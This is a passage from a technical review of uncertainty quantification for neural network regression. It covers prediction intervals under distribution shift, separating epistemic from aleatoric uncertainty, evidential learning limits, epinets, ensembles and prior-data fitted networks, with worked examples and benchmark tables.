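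How much the interval widens is harder to justify. In the network with one weight and one intercept, starting the intercept at 20 instead of 10 would leave the output at x = 1 unchanged but raise it at x = 0 from 5.5 to 10.5. No observation supports one starting value over the other. A prior also has arbitrary settings, but it is an assumption about the function, and the rules of probability determine how much each new observation should reduce the uncertainty. With PI3NN, the reduction depends on how gradient descent splits the adjustment between the bias and the other weights.

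The device also does not adjust for sparse data. PI3NN's loss, like the others, pulls the width towards the size of the training errors, no matter how few examples a region has.

How far an input is from the training data also depends on which features are compared. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises facial expressions. Changing a photograph's background colour alters most of its pixels but shouldn't make the prediction much less certain, whereas changing only the eyes and mouth should. Their uncertainty output therefore reuses the features that the prediction network has learned. PI3NN's width networks don't reuse these features when they start from the raw inputs.

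NOMU has the same problem of scale. Raising B relative to A widens its bounds everywhere, and Heiss and colleagues say the bounds are relative and need calibration. NOMU and PI3NN are best used to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are. A PI3NN interval four times the usual width is a reason to distrust the prediction, but it can't be assumed to have 90% coverage until someone checks it against outcomes from similar inputs.

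### Images unlike the training images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön made this check in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023), for networks that predict a number from a small image. They built 12 datasets, each with between about 6,600 and 20,600 training images. Two have test images like the training images. Four are synthetic variants of those two, with training data that omit either the ends or the middle of the range of outcomes. The other six use real images, and their test images usually come from different countries, hospitals or conditions than the training images.

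They evaluated five basic methods with a 90% target. The constant-width method adds the same margin to every prediction. The Gaussian network uses mean-variance estimation, and the third method is quantile regression. The remaining two methods are ensembles of five networks, one of ordinary point predictors and one of Gaussian networks. Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set that resembled the training data. Any shortfall on the two unshifted datasets would therefore have been surprising, and there was none. The table gives the percentage of test outcomes covered, averaged over five runs:

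| Task and change at test time | Constant width | Gaussian | Quantile regression | Ensemble | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, no change | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cell count, unseen ends | 55 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 59 |
| Cell count, unseen middle | 64 | 66 | 64 | 68 | 71 |
| Chair angle, no change | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Chair angle, unseen ends | 62 | 62 | 66 | 61 | 62 |
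| Chair angle, unseen middle | 66 | 69 | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 87 | 84 | 82 | 87 | 87 |
| Heart volume, before instead of after contraction | 60 | 73 | 71 | 71 | 80 |
| Brain tumour size, new scans | 89 | 87 | 88 | 88 | 87 |
| Skin lesion size, Austria to Australia | 71 | 80 | 72 | 74 | 82 |
| Cell nuclei area, new hospital | 84 | 59 | 68 | 81 | 55 |
| Building area, US cities to rural Austria | 64 | 70 | 76 | 77 | 81 |

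In the cell-count row with unseen ends, the training images had counts from about 50 to 150, and the test images had counts from 1 to 200. If the test counts are evenly spread and coverage stayed at 90% within the familiar half, the quantile network's overall coverage of 52% means it covered only about 14% of the outcomes in the unfamiliar half. Gustafsson and colleagues also built versions with intermediate ranges, and coverage fell step by step as the range widened.

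Constant-width intervals are a useful baseline for the location test because they cannot widen. If quantile regression widened its intervals on unfamiliar images, it should have had much better coverage than constant-width intervals. Across the ten shifted datasets, its coverage averaged 71%, against 70% for constant width. It was better on six and worse on four. This comparison is indirect because the two methods also make different point predictions, and even a wide interval can miss if it is badly placed.

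Gustafsson and colleagues ran a more direct test with a Gaussian network. They set a limit on its variance output that about 95% of validation images satisfied, and accepted only test images below that limit. When training omitted the middle of the range of cell counts, about half of the test images should have been unfamiliar, yet 97% were accepted. When training omitted the middle of the range of chair angles, 98% were accepted. In both cases, the variance output did not rise enough in the gap to flag the unfamiliar images. Fewer images were accepted when training omitted the ends of the range instead: 69% of the cell images and 92% of the chair images.

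The same networks did contain information about how unfamiliar an image was. A separate density model was fitted to the network's internal features on the training images, then used to reject unfamiliar images. On the cell images, where the middle of the range was missing from training, 49% of the test images were accepted, and coverage rose from 66% before rejection to 89% on the accepted images. So the problem was at least partly that the loss did not train the variance output to use this information.

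The density model helped much less on real images. For heart volume, it rejected 29% of the test images but raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Gustafsson and colleagues do not know why the real and synthetic results differ so much, but suggest that real images may need better density models.

### Tests from 2026

Newer tests on other kinds of data have found the same pattern. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods on seven engineering datasets, using test cases like the training data, a soft shift and a hard shift. Coverage held on cases like the training data, fell under the soft shift and collapsed under the hard shift. No method that made a prediction for every case kept its target coverage under the hard shift. The conclusions were the same whether each method was carefully tuned or run with fixed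 settings.

The study found no statistically detectable difference between the methods' Winkler scores at the first level, so a developer who compared them only on familiar data would have had little basis for predicting which would fail least after a shift.

*SteelAgent* (2026) provides a clear example of intervals that fail to widen where training data are missing. It predicted the tensile strength of steel with quantile regression, then adjusted the 90% intervals using held-out data. On a random sample of 1,636 test cases, the intervals covered 91.0% of outcomes and had a mean width of 378 megapascals. When the test cases came from a data source left out of training, coverage fell as low as 37.6%. Yet mean widths across all the tests stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals, at most 9% above the mean for the random sample. The model consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees, whose outputs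 are constant beyond the range of the training data, so part of the failure may be specific to trees.

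## Whether one interval can tell ignorance from noise

A network that widened its intervals wherever data were missing could still fail to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because the bounds might not show how much of the width comes from each. For example, two inputs could have the same interval, one because the outcomes are noisy and the other because there were few training data near it.

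At input A, a forecaster knows that the mean outcome is 0 and the noise variance is 1. At input B, the noise variance is only 0.25, but the forecaster doesn't know the mean and describes it with a normal distribution centred on 0 with a variance of 0.75. The total variance is 1 at both inputs, so if the noise is also normal, both have a 95% interval of 0 ± 1.96.

Suppose the forecaster observes one outcome at each input, and both outcomes equal 2. The interval at A does not change, because the forecaster already knew the mean. At B, the outcome is evidence about the mean. Bayes' rule gives it a weight of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, so the estimate moves from 0 to 1.5. The variance of the mean falls to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives a total variance of 0.4375, and the interval becomes 1.5 ± 1.30.

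| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the unknown mean | 0 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval for one outcome | 0 ± 1.96 | 0 ± 1.96 |
| The same interval after an outcome of 2 | 0 ± 1.96 | 1.5 ± 1.30 |
| Correlation between two outcomes | 0 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval for the total of 100 outcomes | 0 ± 19.6 | 0 ± 170 |

Outcomes at B all share one unknown mean, so they tend to be high or low together, unlike outcomes at A. An interval for a single outcome doesn't show this difference. That doesn't matter to someone who cares about only one outcome, but someone planning for the total of 100 would need a range almost nine times as wide at B as at A.

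*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) uses this idea to define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about responses not yet observed, which would disappear after infinitely many observations. The interval at B would eventually shrink to ±0.98 around the true mean, while the interval at A would stay at ±1.96.

### Adding an output for ignorance

A designer might try to solve the problem by adding an output for the variance of the mean and training it with the others. The network then makes what researchers call a second-order prediction, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Evidential deep learning methods train a single network to make such predictions. Training data usually contain one outcome per input, so the loss has to compare a second-order prediction with a single number or label.

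Suppose that the network outputs an estimate m of the mean and a variance v for its uncertainty about the mean. One possible loss draws means from that distribution and averages their squared errors, which gives

(y − m)² + v

The second term only adds to the loss, so the best v is zero however few data there are. To prevent this, a designer can subtract a reward for spread, (λ/2) × ln v. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero,

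1 − λ/(2v) = 0

gives v = λ/2. With λ = 1.5, the network outputs the correct variance of 0.75 at B, but it also outputs 0.75 at A, where the correct value is zero. The answer at B would still be 0.75 after a million outcomes there.

Another possible loss averages the forecasts and then scores the average, which is a normal distribution whose variance is the noise variance plus v. This loss depends only on the sum, so it is the same for a noise variance of 1 and v = 0 as for a noise variance of 0.25 and v = 0.75.

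No other loss on single outcomes would work either. Its expected value depends only on the network's output and the forecaster's distribution for one outcome, which is the same at A and B. Every output therefore has the same expected loss at both inputs, so the correct descriptions of A and B can't each be the only best output at their own input.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved results of this kind for classification, using repeated tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. They set two minimal requirements for a loss. The learner's expected uncertainty should never rise as tosses accumulate, and should fall at some point. In the limit, the learner should become certain of the true probability. Averaging an ordinary convex loss, such as squared error or log loss, fails because it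 makes the learner completely certain at all times. Many methods add a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues proved that such a loss also fails if λ is too small or too large.

They acknowledge that the two proofs may not cover some intermediate values of λ. They also note that reducing λ as data accumulate could give the right pattern, but the designer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside.

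In their simulations, the measured uncertainty depends heavily on λ. On a scale from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a uniform distribution, 1,000 tosses of a fair coin gave an uncertainty of 0 with λ = 0.00001, 4.87 with λ = 0.1 and 8.19 with λ = 10. But at the two larger settings, uncertainty fell steadily with more tosses. The results depend almost entirely on the ratio of tosses to λ, as they would if the penalty applied once to the whole dataset. The paper's formula instead applies it to every toss, which would stop the uncertainty from falling. The simulations are therefore good evidence that λ is arbitrary, but not that more data leave the uncertainty unchanged.

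A follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), extends the argument to regression and to any loss that meets certain conditions. The loss used in deep evidential regression, a widely used method, meets one of these conditions. It includes a penalty that multiplies the size of the error by the network's predicted amount of evidence, so a confident prediction can incur a higher loss than an uncertain one even when the confidence is justified.

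The main theorem, as worded in January 2023, is too strong. It rules out every proper loss that meets the conditions, even those for which the honest answer only ties for best. For a coin, the squared error of the average predicted probability is proper and meets one of the conditions. But training needs a loss for which the honest answer is the only best one, and the comparison of A and B shows that no loss on single outcomes has this property.

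Later work largely supports the criticism. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, examined classification, regression and counts. They found that different second-order predictions can fit equally well, a problem of identifiability, and concluded that the resulting measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative rather than absolute. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that evidential methods are better understood as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and that when these methods help in practice, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. They suggest adding uncertainty about the model itself, which requires more computation.

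The impossibility results concern losses that score one outcome at a time, so they do not show that epistemic uncertainty is impossible to estimate. Bengs and colleagues conclude that estimating it requires a Bayesian approach, and that the choice of prior will influence the answer. Other researchers have changed the data instead.

### Joint predictions

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) starts with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network that gives each label a 50% chance might have learned that people disagree about the drawing, or it might have been trained on too few drawings. Its prediction for two people's labels together would distinguish these cases. The four combinations of labels have a 25% chance each if people disagree, whereas rabbit–rabbit and duck–duck have a 50% chance each if everyone would give the same label but the network lacks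 the data to predict which.

An epistemic neural network makes such joint predictions using an extra random input z, called the epistemic index. For any fixed z, the predicted outcomes are independent. Averaging over z makes them dependent, because all outcomes in a joint prediction share one value of z. In the thought experiment, the forecast at A would not depend on z, while the forecast at B would be a normal distribution with mean 0.87z and variance 0.25.

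Scoring predictions of several outcomes together reveals the difference. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a forecast gives to what happened. A network that used A's forecast at both inputs would have the best possible log loss on single outcomes, but on pairs of outcomes at B its expected loss would be 0.41 higher than that of a correct joint forecast. Osband and colleagues prove that a low enough joint loss leads to near-optimal decisions, whereas in some decision problems a network with a low loss on single outcomes can do no better than random guessing.

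However, they trained their epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one, with the usual loss on single outcomes rather than joint loss. Part of the epinet is a "prior network" with fixed random weights, whose output varies with z from the start. During training, the rest of the epinet learns to compensate for this variation where there are data, so the variation that remains indicates epistemic uncertainty. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the initial uncertainty comes from the designer's choice of prior network and not from the loss.

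One version of this method also randomly perturbs the training outcomes. Osband and colleagues prove that, for a linear function with normal noise, this version approaches exact Bayesian inference as the number of dimensions of z grows. The proof gives the epinet a firmer basis than PI3NN's wide starting intervals have, although the user must still choose the size of the prior network's output. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the epinet had a much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks.

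### Two outcomes for each input

Two independent outcomes for each training input make the difference between A and B measurable. A network might be unable to tell many inputs apart, and so predict 0 for all of them. In one group of these inputs, every input has a mean of 0 and a noise variance of 1, as at A. In the other, the noise variance is 0.25 and the means vary from input to input with a variance of 0.75, as at B. The two groups produce the same distribution of data when each input has only one outcome. When each has two, half the squared difference between the outcomes averages to the noise variance, which is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

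The epistemic part can be calculated from the prediction errors. If the two outcomes are independent of each other and of the training data, the product

(y₁ − f̂(x)) × (y₂ − f̂(x))

averages (f(x) − f̂(x))², because the noise in one outcome is unrelated to the noise in the other. The product averages 0 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. It also includes systematic error, which ensemble disagreement misses.

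Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, developed this idea for discrete responses such as labels and text. They train a model to predict pairs of responses and measure how much knowing the first would change its prediction of the second. Suppose that a model gives every coin a 50% chance of heads. If all the coins are fair, seeing one toss does not change the forecast for the next. If half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, a first head raises the chance of a second to 82%. The variance of the true probability around the prediction is then

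0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16

which is 0.4², the square of the model's error for each coin.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies on average, the variance calculated this way is correct on average for inputs that the model treats alike. The result also gives a range for the true probability. For example, if the variance is at most 0.0005, at least 95% of such coins have a true probability within 10 percentage points of the prediction.

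They tested the method on small photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled, so the share of people choosing each label was known fairly precisely. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the central pixels. Every method learned from the same two labels per image at each training step, but the other methods treated them as separate examples. The table compares each method's predicted squared error, which is its estimate of epistemic uncertainty, with the actual squared error:

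| Method | Predicted, original images | Actual, original images | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate didn't change when its actual error nearly tripled. The epinet's estimate rose on the harder version but was too low on both, so its good joint predictions on ImageNet don't mean its uncertainty is the right size on other tasks. The distance-aware network, which is designed to be less certain about inputs far from its training data, gave an almost exactly correct estimate when trained on pairs.

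These are averages over test images like the training images, and the guarantee holds only if the predictions for pairs are calibrated. The image models sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage them. In another experiment, a language model answered questions about the digits of π. Its confidence score should never exceed 1 but occasionally reached about 10,000, usually when the first response was malformed and unlike anything in the training data.

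### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from pairs of labels to any number. Its example is a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The scans it gives a 50% chance may all be ambiguous, or half may show a bone that clearly needs a cast and half a bone that clearly doesn't. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors independently label each scan, all four combinations of labels are equally common in the first case, while the doctors always agree in the second.

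A model is higher-order calibrated if, for each group of inputs that receive the same prediction, the predicted mixture of probabilities matches the real mixture in the group. The correct mixture is entirely 50% for the ambiguous scans, and half 0% and half 100% for the clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues prove, without assuming anything about how the data arise, that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average over the group.

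The guarantee applies to the group, not to each input. In a regression version with equal numbers of inputs like A and B, the average noise variance would be 0.625, which is wrong for every input.

With k labels per input, a model can approximate full higher-order calibration with an error that shrinks as 1/√k. Two labels are enough if uncertainty is measured by variance or a similar squared measure. More labels give a more detailed picture, but the amount of data that one of the proposed procedures needs grows as the number of classes to the power k. With ten classes, that factor is 100 for two labels per input and 100,000 for five.

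This work seems to conflict with the conclusion of Bengs and colleagues that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian. They argue that the necessary data cannot exist, because each input has one fixed true distribution and so there is no sample of different distributions to learn from. Ahdritz and colleagues average over many inputs that the model treats alike, and the true distributions vary among these inputs. Both positions are correct under their own definitions of what varies. The disagreement matters when a user needs to know about one particular input, because repeated labels at other inputs cannot show where that input falls within its group.

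The larger obstacle is that many outcomes happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as an example, and the same is true of a machine failure, a flight delay or a house sale. They regard this limit as inherent in the task, since a model that can't distinguish the inputs in a group can't tell the two X-ray cases apart without repeated outcomes. The limit rules out the method for much of the data used to train interval networks. Laboratory measurements and human ratings are more promising because people can repeat them.

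### A separate signal for unfamiliar inputs

Repeated outcomes also don't help at inputs unlike any in the data. For those, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz leave the interval as a measure of noise and add a separate warning signal, the orthonormal certificates mentioned earlier. The certificates use the features φ(x) that a trained network computes in its last hidden layer. Each certificate is a weighted sum of those features, and training adjusts the weights so that the result is close to zero for every training example. The score for a new input is the sum of the squared certificates:

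score(x) = ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖²

where the columns of C hold the weights of the certificates. Weights of zero would satisfy the training examples perfectly and detect nothing. A penalty therefore keeps each certificate's weights at unit length and makes the certificates perpendicular to one another, which is what "orthonormal" means.

For example, suppose a network has two features that are equal for every training example. The certificate (feature 1 − feature 2)/√2 is then always zero on the training data. A new input with features 3 and 1 gets a score of 2, so it stands out. But an input with features 30 and 30 gets a score of 0, even if no training example had features above 5. Certificates detect combinations of features that the training data lack, but can miss an input that is extreme along a familiar direction. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz analyse normally distributed features and likewise conclude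 that detection depends on the unfamiliar data varying in different directions from the training data.

The certificates were tested on four image datasets with ten classes each, using a classifier trained on five classes and treating the other five as unfamiliar. The measure was the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing. Certificates averaged 90%, or 86% without the penalty that keeps them diverse. A method based on dropout also averaged 90% but required retraining the whole network, whereas the certificates work with an existing one.

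The results are weaker evidence about separating ignorance from noise. The entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which measures the total of both kinds of uncertainty, averaged 87%. Few images in these datasets are ambiguous, so high total uncertainty usually means the image is unfamiliar. A test with many ambiguous but familiar images would have been more informative.

All four datasets also involve classification. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz recommend training certificates with the same loss as the main task, which for regression is often squared error. With squared error, linear certificates find the directions in which the training features vary least, which is a form of principal component analysis. A baseline using principal component analysis averaged only 59% on the images. That baseline may not have used the same directions, but its result is a reason to test certificates on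 regression before relying on them.

Even a reliable certificate would not show how much to widen an interval. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz point out that their two measures describe "different quantities in different units" and leave combining them to future work. In an age-prediction task, the interval's width would be in years, while the certificate score would be a sum of squared feature values whose scale depends on the network. A user could take a high score at input B as a sign that the mean is uncertain, but could not work out the variance of 0.75 from it.

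## Ensembles and training across many datasets

The methods described so far do not train a single network to widen its interval when the data leave f uncertain. To address this, some researchers train several interval networks and add a margin for their disagreement. Others train one network on millions of simulated datasets, each with its own f, so that it learns to include uncertainty about f in its predictions.

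### Adding the spread of the bounds

Pearce and colleagues train m networks with the QD loss on the same data, each from different random starting weights. If the networks' upper bounds at some input are u₁ to u_m, with mean ū, the ensemble's upper bound is

ū + 1.96σ, where σ² = [(u₁ − ū)² + … + (u_m − ū)²] / (m − 1)

The combined lower bound is the mean of the networks' lower bounds minus 1.96 times their standard deviation. Suppose five networks give upper bounds of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.5. The mean is 2.2 and the squared deviations sum to 0.26, so the standard deviation is √(0.26/4), or 0.255. The combined upper bound is 2.2 + 1.96 × 0.255 = 2.70, which is higher than any of the five.

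Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the bounds are normally distributed, σ estimated from five of them can easily be from 0.35 to 1.67 times the true value. Unlike the formula, the code released with the paper divides the margin by √m, which would lower the bound in the example to 2.42. The published results may therefore come from these narrower intervals.

A more basic flaw is that the formula adds half-widths when it should add variances. Each network's interval already includes a half-width for noise, and the formula adds a second for disagreement between the networks. If the noise and the disagreement both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a half-width of 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92, but the correct half-width is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77. The interval is then 41% too wide, which is the worst case, and covers 99.4% of outcomes instead of 95%. If the disagreement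 is a tenth of the noise, the interval is about 9% too wide and covers 96.8%.

A later alternative, the split-normal mixture, avoids this double counting. Each network outputs a point prediction as well as two bounds. The method fits a curve made of two half-normals to each network's output, with the peak at the point prediction and the spread on each side set to match that side's bound. It then averages the curves and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the result as the final interval. If each of the five networks above has a symmetric interval with a half-width of 1.96, the mixture's upper bound is 2.25, because disagreement of 0.255 adds very little to noise with a standard deviation of 1. On benchmark data, the mixture gives narrower intervals than the older rule applied to the same networks, with slightly lower coverage.

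### A gap in the training data

Pearce and colleagues tested their ensemble on a curve with a gap in the training data. Outcomes were 0.02x³ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. They drew 50 training inputs between −4 and −1 and 50 between 1 and 4, and trained ten networks. The networks disagreed more between −1 and 1, below −4, and above 4. The noise was the same everywhere, so it cannot explain the increase, and this ensemble therefore passes the location test on this curve.

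Pearce and colleagues say it is difficult to judge whether the intervals widened by the right amount. The true curve suggests that they should widen much less in the gap between the two halves of the data than beyond the data. In the gap, the curve only rises from −0.02 to 0.02, so a nearly flat line joining the two halves would be almost right. Beyond the data, the curve steepens, while ReLU networks eventually continue in straight lines. A straight line continuing from x = 4 with the curve's slope at that point would be 0.26 too low at x = 5, more than four times the standard deviation of the noise, and 1.12 too low at x = 6. All ten networks would make a similar error there, and their disagreement does not measure an error they share.

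That may be one reason why ensembles also lost coverage in the tests on unfamiliar images described earlier.

### Ten benchmark datasets

Pearce and colleagues then compared ensembles of five QD networks with ensembles of five mean-variance networks, a method usually called deep ensembles. The target was 95%, and widths are in standard deviations of the outcome:

| Dataset | Examples | Coverage, QD | Coverage, mean-variance | Width, QD | Width, mean-variance |
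|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 506 | 92% | 89% | 1.16 | 0.87 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 94% | 92% | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Energy | 768 | 97% | 99% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 96% | 97% | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 98% | 99% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 95% | 96% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 95% | 96% | 2.27 | 2.69 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 92% | 90% | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| Yacht | 308 | 96% | 98% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
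| Song year | 515,345 | 96% | 96% | 2.48 | 2.91 |

Both methods missed the target on the Boston housing, concrete and wine datasets. The QD ensemble fell short by one point on concrete, which could be due to chance. It fell short by three points on Boston housing and wine, which is probably not due to chance, since those shortfalls are about three standard errors. All three datasets are small, but both methods reached the target on the yacht dataset, which has only 308 examples.

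Pearce and colleagues report that QD intervals were 11.6% narrower on average. This figure leaves out Boston housing and concrete, where the QD intervals were wider but had better coverage. If the yacht data are also left out, the average reduction falls to about 7%.

The benchmark supports the QD ensemble as a practical method, but it provides little evidence about how well disagreement among the networks measures epistemic uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues did not report results for single QD networks on these datasets, so the table doesn't show how much coverage ensembling added. They also tuned λ separately for several datasets, and a higher λ raises coverage whether or not the networks disagree.

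### Retraining on simulated outcomes

All the networks in such an ensemble learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects randomness in training but not sampling variance. The bootstrap addresses this by training each network on a resampled copy of the data. But each copy repeats some examples and omits others, so each network learns from fewer distinct examples. Sluijterman and colleagues found that this often raised the prediction error by around 20%. Pearce and colleagues also got worse results from resampling, and suspected that it would need a much larger ensemble.

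Sluijterman and colleagues' bootstrapped deep ensembles keep the original networks and their accuracy. The method first trains mean-variance networks on the full data, saving a copy of each after 70% of its training. For each finished network, it then draws a simulated outcome for every training input from the normal distribution the network predicts. It repeats the last 30% of training from that network's saved copy, using the simulated outcomes instead of the real ones. Because retraining starts from a late copy, the network will probably settle near its previous solution. The difference between the two versions' predictions then mostly reflects the change in outcomes, and the average squared difference estimates the sampling variance.

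For an ensemble of M networks, the variance of the average prediction is

sampling variance + (training variance / M)

A plain ensemble's variance estimate has two errors that partly cancel. It omits the sampling variance, and it includes the full disagreement among single networks, although averaging reduces the effect of that disagreement. In a simulation modelled on the Boston housing data, the method estimated a sampling variance of 0.91 and a training variance of 1.52, so an average of five networks has a variance of 0.91 + 1.52/5 = 1.21. The usual deep-ensemble formula, which divides the squared deviations by five instead of four, would give about 1.22, which matches only by coincidence. In a simulation modelled on the concrete data, it would give 5.2, while the correct figure is 7.3.

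Sluijterman and colleagues built eight such simulations. For each, they fitted decision-tree models to a real dataset, treated those models as the true f and the true noise level, and generated 100 new datasets so they could check coverage at each input. Compared with plain deep ensembles, the extra step improved 80% confidence intervals in seven of the eight simulations and 80% prediction intervals in six. In the concrete simulation, the typical coverage error at an input fell from 29 to 16 percentage points for confidence intervals, and from 12 to 9 for prediction intervals. Training took 30% longer.

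They also tested QD ensembles. In seven of the eight simulations, the QD ensembles' prediction intervals had larger coverage errors than those of the bootstrapped ensembles. In the power-plant simulation, the typical error was 15 percentage points for the QD ensemble and 3 for the bootstrapped one. The QD intervals there were 1.8 times as wide, so most of their error probably came from covering too many outcomes, as one would expect from a formula that adds half-widths.

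Sampling variance matters more when there is less data. In a simulation based on the protein dataset, it was the larger of the two parts with fewer than 5,000 examples, and it was still substantial with many more.

### Shared errors that look like noise

Retraining on simulated outcomes does not help when all the networks are wrong in the same way. Sluijterman and colleagues found that the confidence intervals had low coverage at some inputs with a large bias. In *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that such errors also corrupt the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. A mean-variance network's expected variance output is the noise variance plus the squared error in f̂, the same sum that the error model of Lahlou and colleagues learns.

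If the noise variance is 1 and every network's prediction is 1 too low, every network will estimate a noise variance of about 2. Because their predictions agree, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero, and the whole error is treated as noise. This assumes that the networks have not memorised their training outcomes. Memorising them would lower the variance output instead.

In this example the prediction interval is centred 1 too low, but its half-width is 1.96 × √2 = 2.77, so it still covers 96% of outcomes. The ensemble therefore passes the coverage test, but it fails the separation test because it counts a correctable error as irreducible. This matters to someone who uses the split to decide where to collect more data.

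To measure what each method captures, Jiménez and colleagues simulated a curve that oscillates rapidly where inputs are rare and noise is low. They trained networks on 20 independently drawn datasets with ten random starts each, and used the variance of all 200 predictions as a reference. The results with 100 training examples were:

| Method | Reported epistemic variance | Average size of the bias |
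|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.084 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.127 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 |

The methods in the last three rows approximate a Bayesian network. The deep ensemble's squared bias averages at least 0.147² = 0.022, three times its reported variance. With 500 examples, its reported variance fell to 0.004, but the bias was still 0.100.

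The table supports the claim about bias better than the claim that each method captures only part of the variance. Three methods gave variance estimates above the reference, two of them by a factor of 50 or more. Jiménez and colleagues attribute these high estimates to a failure to learn the function, but the estimates do not fit their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The deep ensemble's shortfall is also larger than missing sampling variance can explain. Jiménez and colleagues report that training randomness, which a deep ensemble should detect, was the larger part of the reference variance at almost every input. Differences in how long the networks trained may account for some of the gap. The reference variance is also for a single network, whose predictions vary more than an ensemble's average.

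A second test used 1.2 million New York taxi trips, divided into 100 separate subsets to imitate fresh samples. The reference variance was 0.0129, including 0.0096 from training randomness. A deep ensemble gave an estimate of 0.0083 and a bootstrap ensemble 0.0082, so both captured most of the training part and little or none of the sampling part. The deep ensemble's estimate was too low at roughly 70% to 80% of test points. But the noise variance was about 0.12, so including the missing variance would have widened a prediction interval by less than 2%.

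Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that one alternative, training a second model to predict the first one's errors on new data, is robust to bias. Lahlou and colleagues use this approach, but it estimates only the total error unless the noise level is known.

### One network, many simulated datasets

The argument that a single network learns only noise assumed that f is fixed. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) learns from tasks in which f varies. Each training step has four parts:

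1. A simulator draws a task at random, consisting of a function and a noise distribution.
2. It generates a table of n examples from that task, plus one further case with input x and outcome y.
3. The network receives the whole table and x, and outputs a probability distribution for y.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network would have given y a higher probability.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table and a new input, and the network returns a predicted distribution. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of that distribution bound a 95% prediction interval.

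The best possible output follows from the same reasoning as before, except that the network's input now includes the table D. Many simulated tasks could have produced the same table, and the outcome at x differs among them. Writing φ for a task, the distribution that minimises the expected loss is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | x, D) dφ

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. The first factor inside the integral represents the noise, and the second represents the remaining uncertainty about the task. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* that any other output has a higher expected loss. The excess equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive distribution to the output, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

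Suppose that every simulated task is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the simulator draws the means from a very wide range. Across all simulated tables with four observations, the difference between the next outcome and the table's average has a standard deviation of 1.118s. The best 95% interval is therefore ±2.19s, which is what the forecaster with four observations needed. For tables of other sizes, the best interval also matches the half-widths calculated earlier. A network trained on these tables with the pinball loss would have the bounds of these intervals as its targets. The intervals narrow as data accumulate, whereas the bounds that minimise the pinball losses on a single small dataset move apart.

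The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which makes predictions from small and medium-sized tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN was trained on about 130 million simulated datasets with nonlinear relations, noise that varies with the input, and both numerical and categorical features.

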